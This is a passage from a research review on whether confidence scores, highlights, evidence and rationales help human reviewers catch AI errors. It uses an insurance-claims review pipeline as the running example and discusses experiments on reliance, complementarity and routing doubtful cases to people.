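| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Some of these figures differ between the study's text and its table. For people who saw no uncertainty, agreement with wrong answers is 51.7% in the text and 47.2% in the table. The figures above come from the text, because those average out to the overall rates of 67.4% and 73.0%. The table's figures would make word shading look worse, with agreement with wrong answers up by 11 points instead of about 6.

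Word shading was the only display that significantly changed overall agreement, raising it by about 6 points on both right and wrong answers. Based on the percentages, d′ hardly changed, from 0.9 to 1.0, while the criterion c rose from 0.5 to 0.7. People became less inclined to object, although the red marks were supposed to give them reasons to. The researchers suggest that scores on single words offer local reassurance, which is plausible if most of the text is unshaded, but they did not test this explanation.

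Participants checked less when they had step scores. They clicked links on about 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for participants who saw no uncertainty. (The link figures may be clicks per question rather than shares of questions, since one range in the study's table reaches 103%.) One participant saw no need to verify because "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

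The search data only partly fit the neglect that critics of displays worry about. People with step scores searched on 34% of the questions where the AI was wrong and 16% of those where it was right. The first figure matches the average for people without scores, so the searches that people with scores skipped were mostly about right answers. They clicked fewer links even when the AI was wrong, but they accepted 52% of wrong answers, the same as people who saw no uncertainty.

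Less checking may have done no harm because checking these questions helped so little. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got half the answers right. No display improved accuracy. It was lowest with the whole-answer score, though that difference could be due to chance.

Whole-answer and step scores also made people less confident in their own answers. Some loss of confidence could be useful if it led an insurance reviewer to escalate a doubtful claim, but the participants could answer only "yes" or "no". The study gives two sets of figures for confidence in the AI, one showing that step scores raised it and the other showing that they lowered it.

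The comparison is hard to interpret because the displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from a different method than the other two, and each level had its own kind of picture. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method in practice, which is a fair defence if the aim is to compare products as a company might build them. But the comparison can't show whether the step percentages discouraged searching or whether a neat diagram of the arguments would have done so without numbers. Another reason accuracy didn't rise may be that the scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, since the researchers didn't select the answers for the quality of their scores.

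### Which words to highlight

Token probabilities measure confidence in wording, so Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested an alternative on computer code in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. They gave 30 programmers three short programs containing mistakes made by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and ten minutes to fix each one.

Each programmer fixed one program with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 69%, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. To identify the likely edits, the researchers had asked six other programmers to fix the same code and marked every token that at least four of them changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about 200 characters across the three programs.

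| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed when not highlighted | – | 23% | 47% |

People were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, and many programmers ran out of time. People would have changed nearly half of the edit-based tokens without highlighting, and highlighting raised that to about two thirds (last two rows). Highlighting improbable tokens made almost no difference to whether people changed them.

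The probability-based highlights frequently landed on correct code because Codex often assigned low probability to the start of a block or a variable name. In one program, they missed a wrong function name and several words that don't exist in Python. One programmer said of the highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

The edit-based highlights came from people who had already fixed the same programs, an advantage no real product would have. Vasconcelos and colleagues think companies could train a general version on records of users' edits. An insurer could try the same with its senior adjusters' corrections. The system would learn only from errors the adjusters noticed, so if they routinely overlooked a misread exclusion, it would leave that exclusion unmarked.

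Highlighting improbable words did change people's behaviour in another experiment, but in the opposite direction from the medical experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from a law-school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. For one group, the researchers coloured words red if their probability was below about 37% and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%.

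On the logic questions, people who saw the colours followed wrong advice less often than people who saw plain advice. They also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that difference could be due to chance, and their final answers were no more accurate. In the bean task, they were less willing to adopt a good estimate in full.

The colours made people more sceptical in this experiment and more compliant in the medical one, possibly because the set-ups differed. Bo and colleagues' participants already had an answer of their own, so a red word may have given them a reason to keep it, whereas the medical participants had no first answer to defend. Bo and colleagues' participants also saw a reminder on every page of what the colours meant. People did not clearly get better at telling right advice from wrong in either experiment.

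Highlighting worked better when it drew attention to something people could look up. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. Their AI search tool tended to get one car's cargo space wrong because it confused the figures for seats up and seats folded down. In a second experiment, people who saw colour-coded confidence marks on the tool's answers spotted incorrect information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions than people who didn't. Shoppers who doubt a cargo figure know what to search for, which isn't true of readers who see a red word in a logical argument.

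### Marks on reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues tested highlights that mark key facts rather than uncertainty. Their method prompts a model to mark the key facts in a question and wherever its reasoning uses them, so a reader sees matching colours in both places. They asked 63 students to judge whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had two minutes for each.

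| | Average time (seconds) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 62 | 79% | 72% |
| Highlighted facts | 47 | 84% | 55% |

With highlights, students worked faster and accepted slightly more of the right answers, but they missed 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% without highlights. The implied d′ (how well they told right answers from wrong ones) fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, and c (their reluctance to object) rose from 0.1 to 0.4, so most of the change came from students objecting less readily.

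Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect" whenever a student ran out of time. Students who read plain reasoning were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout would have counted as a correct judgment if the answer was wrong and as a mistake if it was right, which matches the pattern in the table. The researchers don't report the number of timeouts.

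Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights help when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, students would judge 81.5% of its answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But a student who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, students would miss 45 errors with highlights and 28 without, and an insurer employs reviewers to catch those errors.

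Colour can help people find errors when it leads them to evidence. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested links between phrases in an AI-written summary and the passages they came from. When the summary contained an invented statement, people answered correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without, and they were faster with them. One likely reason for the contrast with the highlighting experiment is that an invented statement has no proper source, so a reader who looks for one will discover the problem. A calculation can be wrong even when every fact it uses is correct. Students in the highlighting experiment accepted an answer that correctly used 17 and 241 but gave their product as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

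Chen and colleagues' interface marks suspected errors in a model's reasoning. It splits the reasoning into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims against web searches and translates inferences into formal logic, which a separate program tests. The reviewer sees suspect steps in red, with lines to the later steps that rely on them, and can click a step to see the evidence against it.

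The researchers tested the detector on 13 long pieces of reasoning in which people had labelled the errors. On average, it found 80% of the errors in each piece, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. When simply asked about each sentence, GPT-5 found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues accept more false alarms because a missed error would force the user to search the whole text. Many of the false alarms arose because wrongly flagging one early step could cause the system to flag the steps after it.

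The samples had about 90 checkable steps each. If ten of those were wrong, the detector would flag about 26 steps, including eight of the ten errors. A reviewer who checked only the flagged steps would find an error in roughly one of every three. Two errors would remain among the other 64 steps, or about one in 32. It makes sense to start with the flagged steps, and a reviewer with little time may reasonably stop there, but she should know that she would miss any errors in the unflagged steps.

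Sixteen people from one university used the interface on two problems and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps more than plain text, but nobody did the same tasks with plain text, and the study doesn't report how many errors participants found. Opinions are weak evidence here, as they were in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The interviews suggest that such an interface might help with factual errors, which people could diagnose at once when they saw the evidence, while subtle logical errors still took time and sometimes expert knowledge.

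A reviewer may not see the full reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that in March 2026 the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users a summary of it. Uncertainty marks on a summary can't point to an error in a step that the summary leaves out.

### Whether unmarked text passes as checked

Highlighting only part of an answer can lead readers to assume that the rest is fine. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of a response, warns that people may think the unmarked text has been checked. It adds that the danger is greatest with errors that a model repeats in every run, since these go unmarked. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a similar failure in scores based on token probabilities. A model added a paragraph of instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs that its source did not support, and the method rated the response among the least risky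 in the set.

Some people do read highlights this way. Several of the programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they took a lack of highlights to mean the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". In the experiment with highlighted facts, one question was how many field goals a player had kicked in the fourth quarter of a football game. The model highlighted two and answered "two". Students accepted this answer, although the passage mentioned a third field goal that was not highlighted.

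Programmers' edits to unmarked code give less support to the idea. With edit-based highlights, programmers left 87.1% of this code unchanged. The published averages imply that they left about 86.9% of the same code unchanged without highlights, so the extra edits to highlighted code did not noticeably reduce editing elsewhere. However, these averages cover all unmarked code, most of which needed no changes, so they could hide a few neglected errors.

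One of the programs failed to handle a special case, and neither the highlights nor the supplied tests revealed this. Three of nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted code with that flaw, compared with three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit-based highlights submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with probability-based highlights and 7.5 for those with none. They may have fixed what was highlighted and stopped, but the groups were too small to confirm this.

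The other experiments are no more decisive. Step scores in the medical study reduced checking without making people accept more wrong answers, and Bo and colleagues' coloured words reduced over-reliance on the logic questions. Word shading in the medical study did make people accept more wrong answers, but the researchers didn't compare errors in shaded words with errors elsewhere. To measure directly whether highlighting makes people miss errors in unmarked text, an experimenter would have to plant similar errors in marked and unmarked passages and show a second group the same text without marks. The experimenter could then compare how many of the errors in the unmarked passages each group caught.

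The better-supported half of the argument is that good marks direct attention. Marks changed what people did when the marked text contained real errors that people could recognise or look up, as with the edit-based highlights and the cargo figures. An insurer that wants to mark parts of a rationale should therefore first measure how often its marks fall on steps that adjusters later correct, and how many corrected steps had no mark.

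Highlights, like hedges, can't mark a missing step, so Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting notes in the margin where an omission is likely. For example, the question "Where was the pipe?" could appear beside the step that applies the exclusion for gradual leaks. The model would have to identify the pipe's location as relevant, but the reviewer would then have a specific fact to look for in the plumber's report.

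## Whether reviewers can add anything where the AI is unsure

Uncertainty displays are meant to help reviewers find errors by checking the model's doubtful claims more closely. This works only if reviewers can judge those claims better than the model did. A margin note such as "Where was the pipe?" helps only if the reviewer can find the answer. But a claim may be doubtful because the policy is ambiguous or the photographs are blurred, and then the reviewer will have the same trouble with it.

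### Why the errors have to fall on different cases

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone on the same cases, which is called complementarity, without their joint answer matching either one's first answer. For example, if a reviewer's first answer is to pay a claim and the model's is to refuse it, the reviewer might end up asking for more documents.

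A reviewer working with a model can do better than she would alone but worse than the model alone. If the model is right on 90% of claims, the reviewer on 70% and the two together on 80%, using only the model would lead to fewer mistakes. The insurer may still have legal or ethical reasons to keep the reviewer.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. If the person never departs from an answer that both of them reached, the final decisions are more accurate than the AI's only when

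AI errors that the person corrects > right AI answers that the person overrules

and more accurate than the person's own only when

own errors dropped for a right AI answer > own right answers dropped for a wrong one

A person can correct an AI error only if she judges the case correctly herself. If she is wrong wherever the AI is wrong, the left side of the first condition is zero for any score.

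Suppose the insurer's model decides 100 claims and gives 40 of them a low score, including 20 of the 26 it gets wrong. Two reviewers, D and E, each get 68 of the 100 claims right working alone. With the display, they accept the model's answer on every high-score claim and decide the low-score claims themselves.

| | High-score claims right (of 60) | Low-score claims right (of 40) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
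| Model alone | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| D alone | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| E alone | 40 | 28 | 68 |
| D with the display | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| E with the display | 54 | 28 | 82 |

Before she had the display, D accepted everything, including all 26 errors. Now she accepts only six errors without question. But she is right on just half of the low-score claims, as the model is, so she overrules a right answer for every error she corrects. She still ends up with 74 correct answers, after spending time on 40 claims. An experimenter who measured only reliance would call this a success.

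E is no more accurate than D overall. Her mistakes fall mostly on claims that are easy for the model, so the same display and the same behaviour lead to eight more correct decisions with her than with D.

Li and Steyvers' formula for the value of good scores doesn't account for this problem. It assumes the person is equally likely to be right whatever the AI's score, but in most real work, some cases are harder for everyone.

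### Better reliance without better decisions

Participants in one early experiment on confidence scores were much like reviewer D. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a classifier, a program that chooses from a fixed set of labels, and it wrote no reasoning.

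Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each fact was the number of people out of ten sharing it who earned more than $50,000. Participants predicted whether the person earned that much, saw the display, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. They did this for 20 practice cases and 40 more, learning the outcome each time. The researchers drew the 40 equally from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%, so uncertain cases were much more common than usual. The AI was right on 75% of the 40 cases, and people working alone were right on 65%.

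Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The other half took the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Participants who saw the confidence took the answer much more often when it was above 80%, and seemingly less often when it was below 60%. Those who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction showed the same pattern.

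Participants understood the confidence scores and acted on them sensibly, but their final answers were no more accurate. They did worse than the AI in every confidence band, although the gap was smaller in the low ones. Following the AI more often when it was confident changed few answers, because participants rarely disagreed with it in those cases. Relying on their own judgement when it was unsure did not help either, because their judgement was no better than the AI's.

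The researchers also tried to give some people an advantage. Half the participants worked with a version of the AI that lacked marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and knew they could see something it could not. This did not help them beat the AI either. But leaving out marital status had lowered the AI's accuracy on ordinary cases only from 84% to 83%, presumably because the other facts made up for most of the missing information, so participants had almost nothing extra to contribute.

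In a second experiment, nine more people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had influenced the AI's prediction, with no confidence score. In principle, they could have added up the bars and seen that the AI was unsure when the bars nearly cancelled out. Like people with no display, they accepted the AI's answer about equally often whether it was sure or not, and they were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people looked only at whether the main reason made sense. Being married is a plausible reason to predict a high income, and it appeared in the chart whether the AI was 55% or 95% sure. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

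### Explanations and acceptance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, also worked with classifiers. They began by noting that several earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was so much better than the people that simply following it would also have made them more accurate. In one of the studies, people recognised fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%.

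Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group worked alone, and every other group saw the AI's answer with its confidence. Most of these groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Each group had about 100 people after screening.

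People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right on 89% of the beer reviews, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People working with the AI also did better than either alone on the other two tasks. Explanations did not measurably improve accuracy, and people who saw the words behind the AI's answer scored 88% on the beer reviews. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept it in either case. But on the book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people found most of its errors on that task obvious.

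The participants could add more than those in Zhang and colleagues' study. For each kind of review, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the half of the cases where it was less confident. It was right on only 18 of those 25 cases, so a careful reader had room to improve on it. The teams gained least on book reviews, where few cases were easy for the AI and hard for people.

But this experiment doesn't show that the confidence scores caused the gains, because every team saw them. Of 409 participants who explained how they had used the AI, 22% mentioned its confidence and 6% described a cut-off, such as accepting anything above 85%.

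One of the explanations came close to testing whether it is enough to direct people to doubtful cases. When the AI's confidence was below a threshold, the display also gave the case for the AI's second choice. People then agreed less often with the AI's doubtful answers, as intended, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Bansal and colleagues observe that someone who doubts an answer still has to work out the right one. They also note that people had to catch the AI's occasional high-confidence errors, which such a display does not help reveal.

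### Confidence and explanations together

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, gave 112 people a version of the income task and asked how sure they were of each of their own predictions before showing them the AI's. One group then saw only the AI's prediction. A second group also saw the AI's confidence, a third saw both of these and how often the AI correctly identified high and low earners in general, and a fourth saw all of this plus explanations.

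Explanations helped people understand the model. When asked which fact had most influenced a particular prediction, 64% of those who had seen explanations chose correctly, and nobody in the other groups did. But the people who saw explanations were no better at recognising wrong predictions, and their own final predictions were no more accurate. Only the group that saw just the prediction and its confidence significantly improved on both the AI's accuracy and its own unaided accuracy. The two groups with more information had less room to improve because they had started out more accurate.

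The biggest improvements came when the person was unsure and the AI was sure. When the person was sure and the AI was not, final answers were about as accurate as first answers. When both were sure, accuracy dropped slightly, and the drop was statistically significant only with explanations. The scores therefore seem to have helped people mainly by showing them when to borrow the AI's answer, whereas an insurer wants its reviewers to correct the model. (Someone who keeps a right answer when the AI is unsure does improve on the AI, but Papantonis and Belle's breakdown compares people only with their own first answers.)

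Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, looked more closely at the cases that matter most to a reviewer, where the AI is wrong and reports low confidence. They combined data from two earlier experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's confidence and either the features behind that decision or a more general account of how the model decides.

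When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people decided correctly, and explanations of the particular decision raised the odds by about half. When the AI was wrong and unsure, the effect of those explanations depended on need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They made people low in this trait less likely to copy the AI's error and people high in it more likely to. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy effortful thinking may use the details to justify the AI's answer.

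This reversal is tentative, since it rests on 133 decisions and has a p-value of 0.041. The study's text also reports much lower rates of copying than its statistical model implies. Among the less keen thinkers, copying falls from 28% to 11% in the text, but from about 81% to 62% for the hiring task according to the model's coefficients, though the direction is the same in both. It would be premature for an insurer to sort its reviewers by personality, but it shouldn't assume that its most thoughtful adjusters won't be swayed by a persuasive rationale.

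### How teams do on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

That average combines two very different results. People and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its answers significantly changed the results. The comparison was between experiments that differed in many other ways, so it could have missed a benefit from good confidence scores in some settings.

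One of the pooled studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same procedure for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI had made unrelated errors, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird teams' accuracy came fairly close to 95%. The hotel teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people who knew little about fake reviews were also poor at judging when to overrule it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the same explanation.

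Newer evidence hasn't changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, read and code experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Teams did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers treat that as an idea to test in future experiments, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also had only small samples of the agents' work checked, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments probably used models now out of date.

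The pattern is similar in health care. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

As models improve, the AI will be better alone in more pipelines. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap" in their clinical examples, where people made fewer corrections when the AI had a large advantage. They also found teams that outperformed both the person and the AI despite automation bias, because the two made errors on different cases.

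### What a reviewer might know that the model doesn't

Many of the experiments behind these averages gave people little chance to contribute. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions that told people whether their answers were right. When people had both explanations and this feedback, teams tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone (0.30, though the uncertainty interval includes zero). When they had explanations but no feedback, teams did worse (−0.31). No experiment in the set varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies may explain this gap.

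Feedback alone is not enough. Zhang and colleagues gave participants feedback after every case, but the participants still gained nothing, because practice could teach them little that the AI had not already learned from the same data.

A stronger reply to the pessimistic reading is that teams gain when the person has information or abilities the AI lacks. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites work by Hemmer and colleagues that identifies these as the two sources of complementarity. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) advises designers to identify such a source in their own case before counting on any benefit. The insurer's reviewer might be able to phone the plumber, or might know that a particular builder always runs pipes inside walls. If she has only the documents the model has already read, she would have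 to read them better than it did to add anything.

A person and an AI working together can outperform either one alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock decisions with help from a language model and a standard ordering algorithm. They did about 10% better than the better of two alternatives, which were people using only the algorithm and the language model using the algorithm without a person. Some human fact-checkers have also outperformed an AI on cases where its confidence was low.

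Extra information is still worthless if it never changes what anyone does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, define the value of consulting a person as the average, over everything she might report, of

value of the best action given her report − value of the model's action given her report

A reviewer's input has no value for a decision if the model's action would remain the best one whatever she said. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that an exclusion applies, and the insurer refuses claims when that chance is above 50%. If the reviewer's reading of the file would move the estimate to 85% on half of such claims and 55% on the other half, she would learn something each time, but the insurer would still refuse them all. If her reading would move it to 95% on two thirds of the claims and 20% on the rest, the insurer would pay the rest, and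 the share of right decisions would rise from 70% to 90%.

The threshold matters as much as the reviewer's knowledge. If the insurer regarded a wrongful refusal as four times as bad as a wrongful payment, it would refuse a claim only when the probability that refusal was correct exceeded 80%. Without a review, it would pay all these claims. The reviewer's reading, which made no difference before, would now change half of the decisions.

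Shah and colleagues found the same effect in five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. In the 10% of cases where a radiologist and the AI disagreed most, consulting the radiologist had no estimated value 11% of the time when the threshold for treatment was a 50% chance of disease. Raising the threshold to 83% increased that share to 97%, with the same radiologists, images and AI probabilities.

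### Testing a pipeline before adding a display

An insurer can find out whether its reviewers resemble D or E before it builds anything. It needs a sample of claims, including enough with low scores, whose right outcome it knows or can establish with a panel of senior adjusters. Reviewers decide these claims with their usual resources, including the telephone, but without seeing the model's answer. The insurer then counts how often only the reviewer was right and how often only the model was.

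For E, the low-score group might look like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 15 | 13 |
| Reviewer wrong | 5 | 7 |

She would correct 13 of the AI's errors and overrule 5 of its right answers, for a net gain of eight. A display that only tells her where to look can't help with the seven claims that both she and the AI got wrong. If she and the AI were equally accurate, their 18 disagreements would still split at least this unevenly about one time in ten, so 40 low-score claims are too few to establish that she is more accurate. With twice as many claims and the same proportions, such a split would happen only about one time in a hundred.

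The insurer should count the high-score claims in the same way. If reviewers also correct more errors than they introduce there, a display with an instruction to accept high-score answers will lose some of that benefit. The insurer should also repeat the count after each change of model, because a more accurate model could make the reviewer's knowledge redundant. What matters is the combined value of the AI's signal and the person's, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes in more formal terms.

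Statistical tools can refine the comparison. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) provides a test of whether experts' judgements contain information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. Complementarity requires such information, but a team whose experts have it may still fail to use it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much information people's decisions add to an AI's predictions, and vice versa. The insurer would then apply Shah and colleagues' question by asking how many refusals or payments any information it found would change.

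If reviewers pass when working alone, a second trial should show them the model's answer and rationale, since seeing these may stop them from making corrections they would otherwise have made. The insurer should show the score on a randomly chosen subset of the claims in this trial. If a reviewer corrects 13 errors unaided but only four after reading the rationale, she has useful knowledge that she isn't applying, and the insurer might do better to ask for her decision before showing her the model's output.

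If reviewers fail the first test, the insurer should change the review process, for example by giving them access to the plumber or sending the doubtful claims to people with more expertise. Simulations in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) suggest that when people and models have little information in common, assigning each case to one or the other may be better than having both work on it.

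## Showing reviewers evidence, verdicts or confidence

Review systems can use a confidence score to select which cases reach a reviewer, and they can also show her the score when she opens a case. An insurer could use the score to select cases without showing it to anyone. The insurer could also give the reviewer the documents behind a recommendation but not the recommendation itself.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both jobs at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. They present the work as a step towards "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise AI whose work is too difficult for them to check unaided. (The more common term, "scalable oversight", also covers work that is simply too plentiful to check.)

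### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as correct.

They then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the same sentences. This AI rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33. The majority answer became the verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. Since the verdict was always "accurate" or "inaccurate", scores ranged from 50% to 100%. In this test, the scores matched accuracy fairly well.

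The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In a first wave of the experiment, 475 online workers checked the sentences without AI help, though they could search the web. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (The study's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

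Jain and colleagues then accepted the AI's verdict whenever its score was above 62% and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. The people were right on 71.3% of those 280 and the AI on 60.5%, so combining them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

These percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, 111 of them in the 280 low-score sentences. Reviewers cut those 111 errors to about 80. The other 125, more than half of the total, were in sentences that were not routed to reviewers, so even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

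The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so the 89.3% is probably a little too high. The gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. Routing worked again when later participants rated the sentences, but the sentences and AI scores were the same, so the threshold still hasn't been tested on new sentences.

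An insurer would probably assign one reviewer to each claim instead of five or six. In the second wave, unaided individuals were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. With one such person per sentence, overall accuracy would be 88.7%, one percentage point better than the AI alone. A current AI rater would be stronger than one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so online workers might improve on its ratings in fewer cases.

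### Nine kinds of help

The second wave had ten groups with about 72 people in each. They rated sentences with scores of 75% or less, and the main analysis covers the 280 that routing would send to people. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the AI rater's output:

- its search results
- its search results and evidence, meaning the quotations it had selected
- its overall verdict
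- its overall verdict and confidence score
- its full rationale (search results, evidence and reasoning) with its verdicts
- its full rationale, verdicts and confidence score
- two full rationales for opposite verdicts, as in a debate
- two further displays that left out the verdict but included the reasoning, the score or both

A program guaranteed that the quotations matched the web pages word for word. The confidence score appeared as a level and a percentage, such as "low (65%)". Both the instructions and a label beside each verdict warned participants that the AI could be wrong.

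| Display | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 72% | about 64% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Verdict and score | about 68% | about 78% | about 53% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Full rationale and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
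| Full rationale, verdicts and score | about 69% | 84% | about 46% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The values marked "about" are calculated from the study's regression coefficients and its other percentages. For d′ and c, a wrong AI verdict counts as a flaw, and a reviewer's answer that differs from the AI's verdict counts as flagging one, even where the display hid the verdict.

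Search results with evidence were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Reviewers who saw them gained eight points when the AI was right and lost no accuracy when it was wrong. The full rationale with verdicts produced a bigger gain when the AI was right, but reviewers did worse than chance when it was wrong.

By this measure, showing people evidence made them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Showing them verdicts mostly made them more willing to agree. Their d′ stayed close to its unaided value, while their criterion rose.

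Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI's searches may find sound information even when its verdict is wrong. The insurer's model might find the right page of the policy and then misread the exclusion. A reviewer who sees only that page can interpret the exclusion herself, whereas one who sees "refuse" and a four-step argument already has the model's interpretation in front of her.

The less successful displays show that withholding the verdict isn't enough. People took longest with search results alone, presumably because they had to read so much, but were hardly more accurate than people with no help. The debate contained about twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. Neither display improved accuracy when the AI was right, so reviewers may have ignored much of what they saw.

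Paying people for accuracy did not fix over-reliance either. The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of anyone who was right at least 80% of the time. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided people were 67.1% accurate with the bonus, compared with 61.4% without it. But people who saw the full rationale with verdicts were still much less accurate on these sentences than unaided people offered the same bonus.

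### Why the best display depends on the cases

Jain and colleagues argue that designers can't choose a display without knowing which cases reviewers will see. We can roughly check this with the table by assuming that reviewers' accuracy rates, one for right AI verdicts and one for wrong ones, stay fixed while the AI's accuracy changes.

| AI is right on | AI alone | Reviewer with evidence | Reviewer with full rationale and verdicts |
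|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| 75% of cases | 75% | 75% | 76% |
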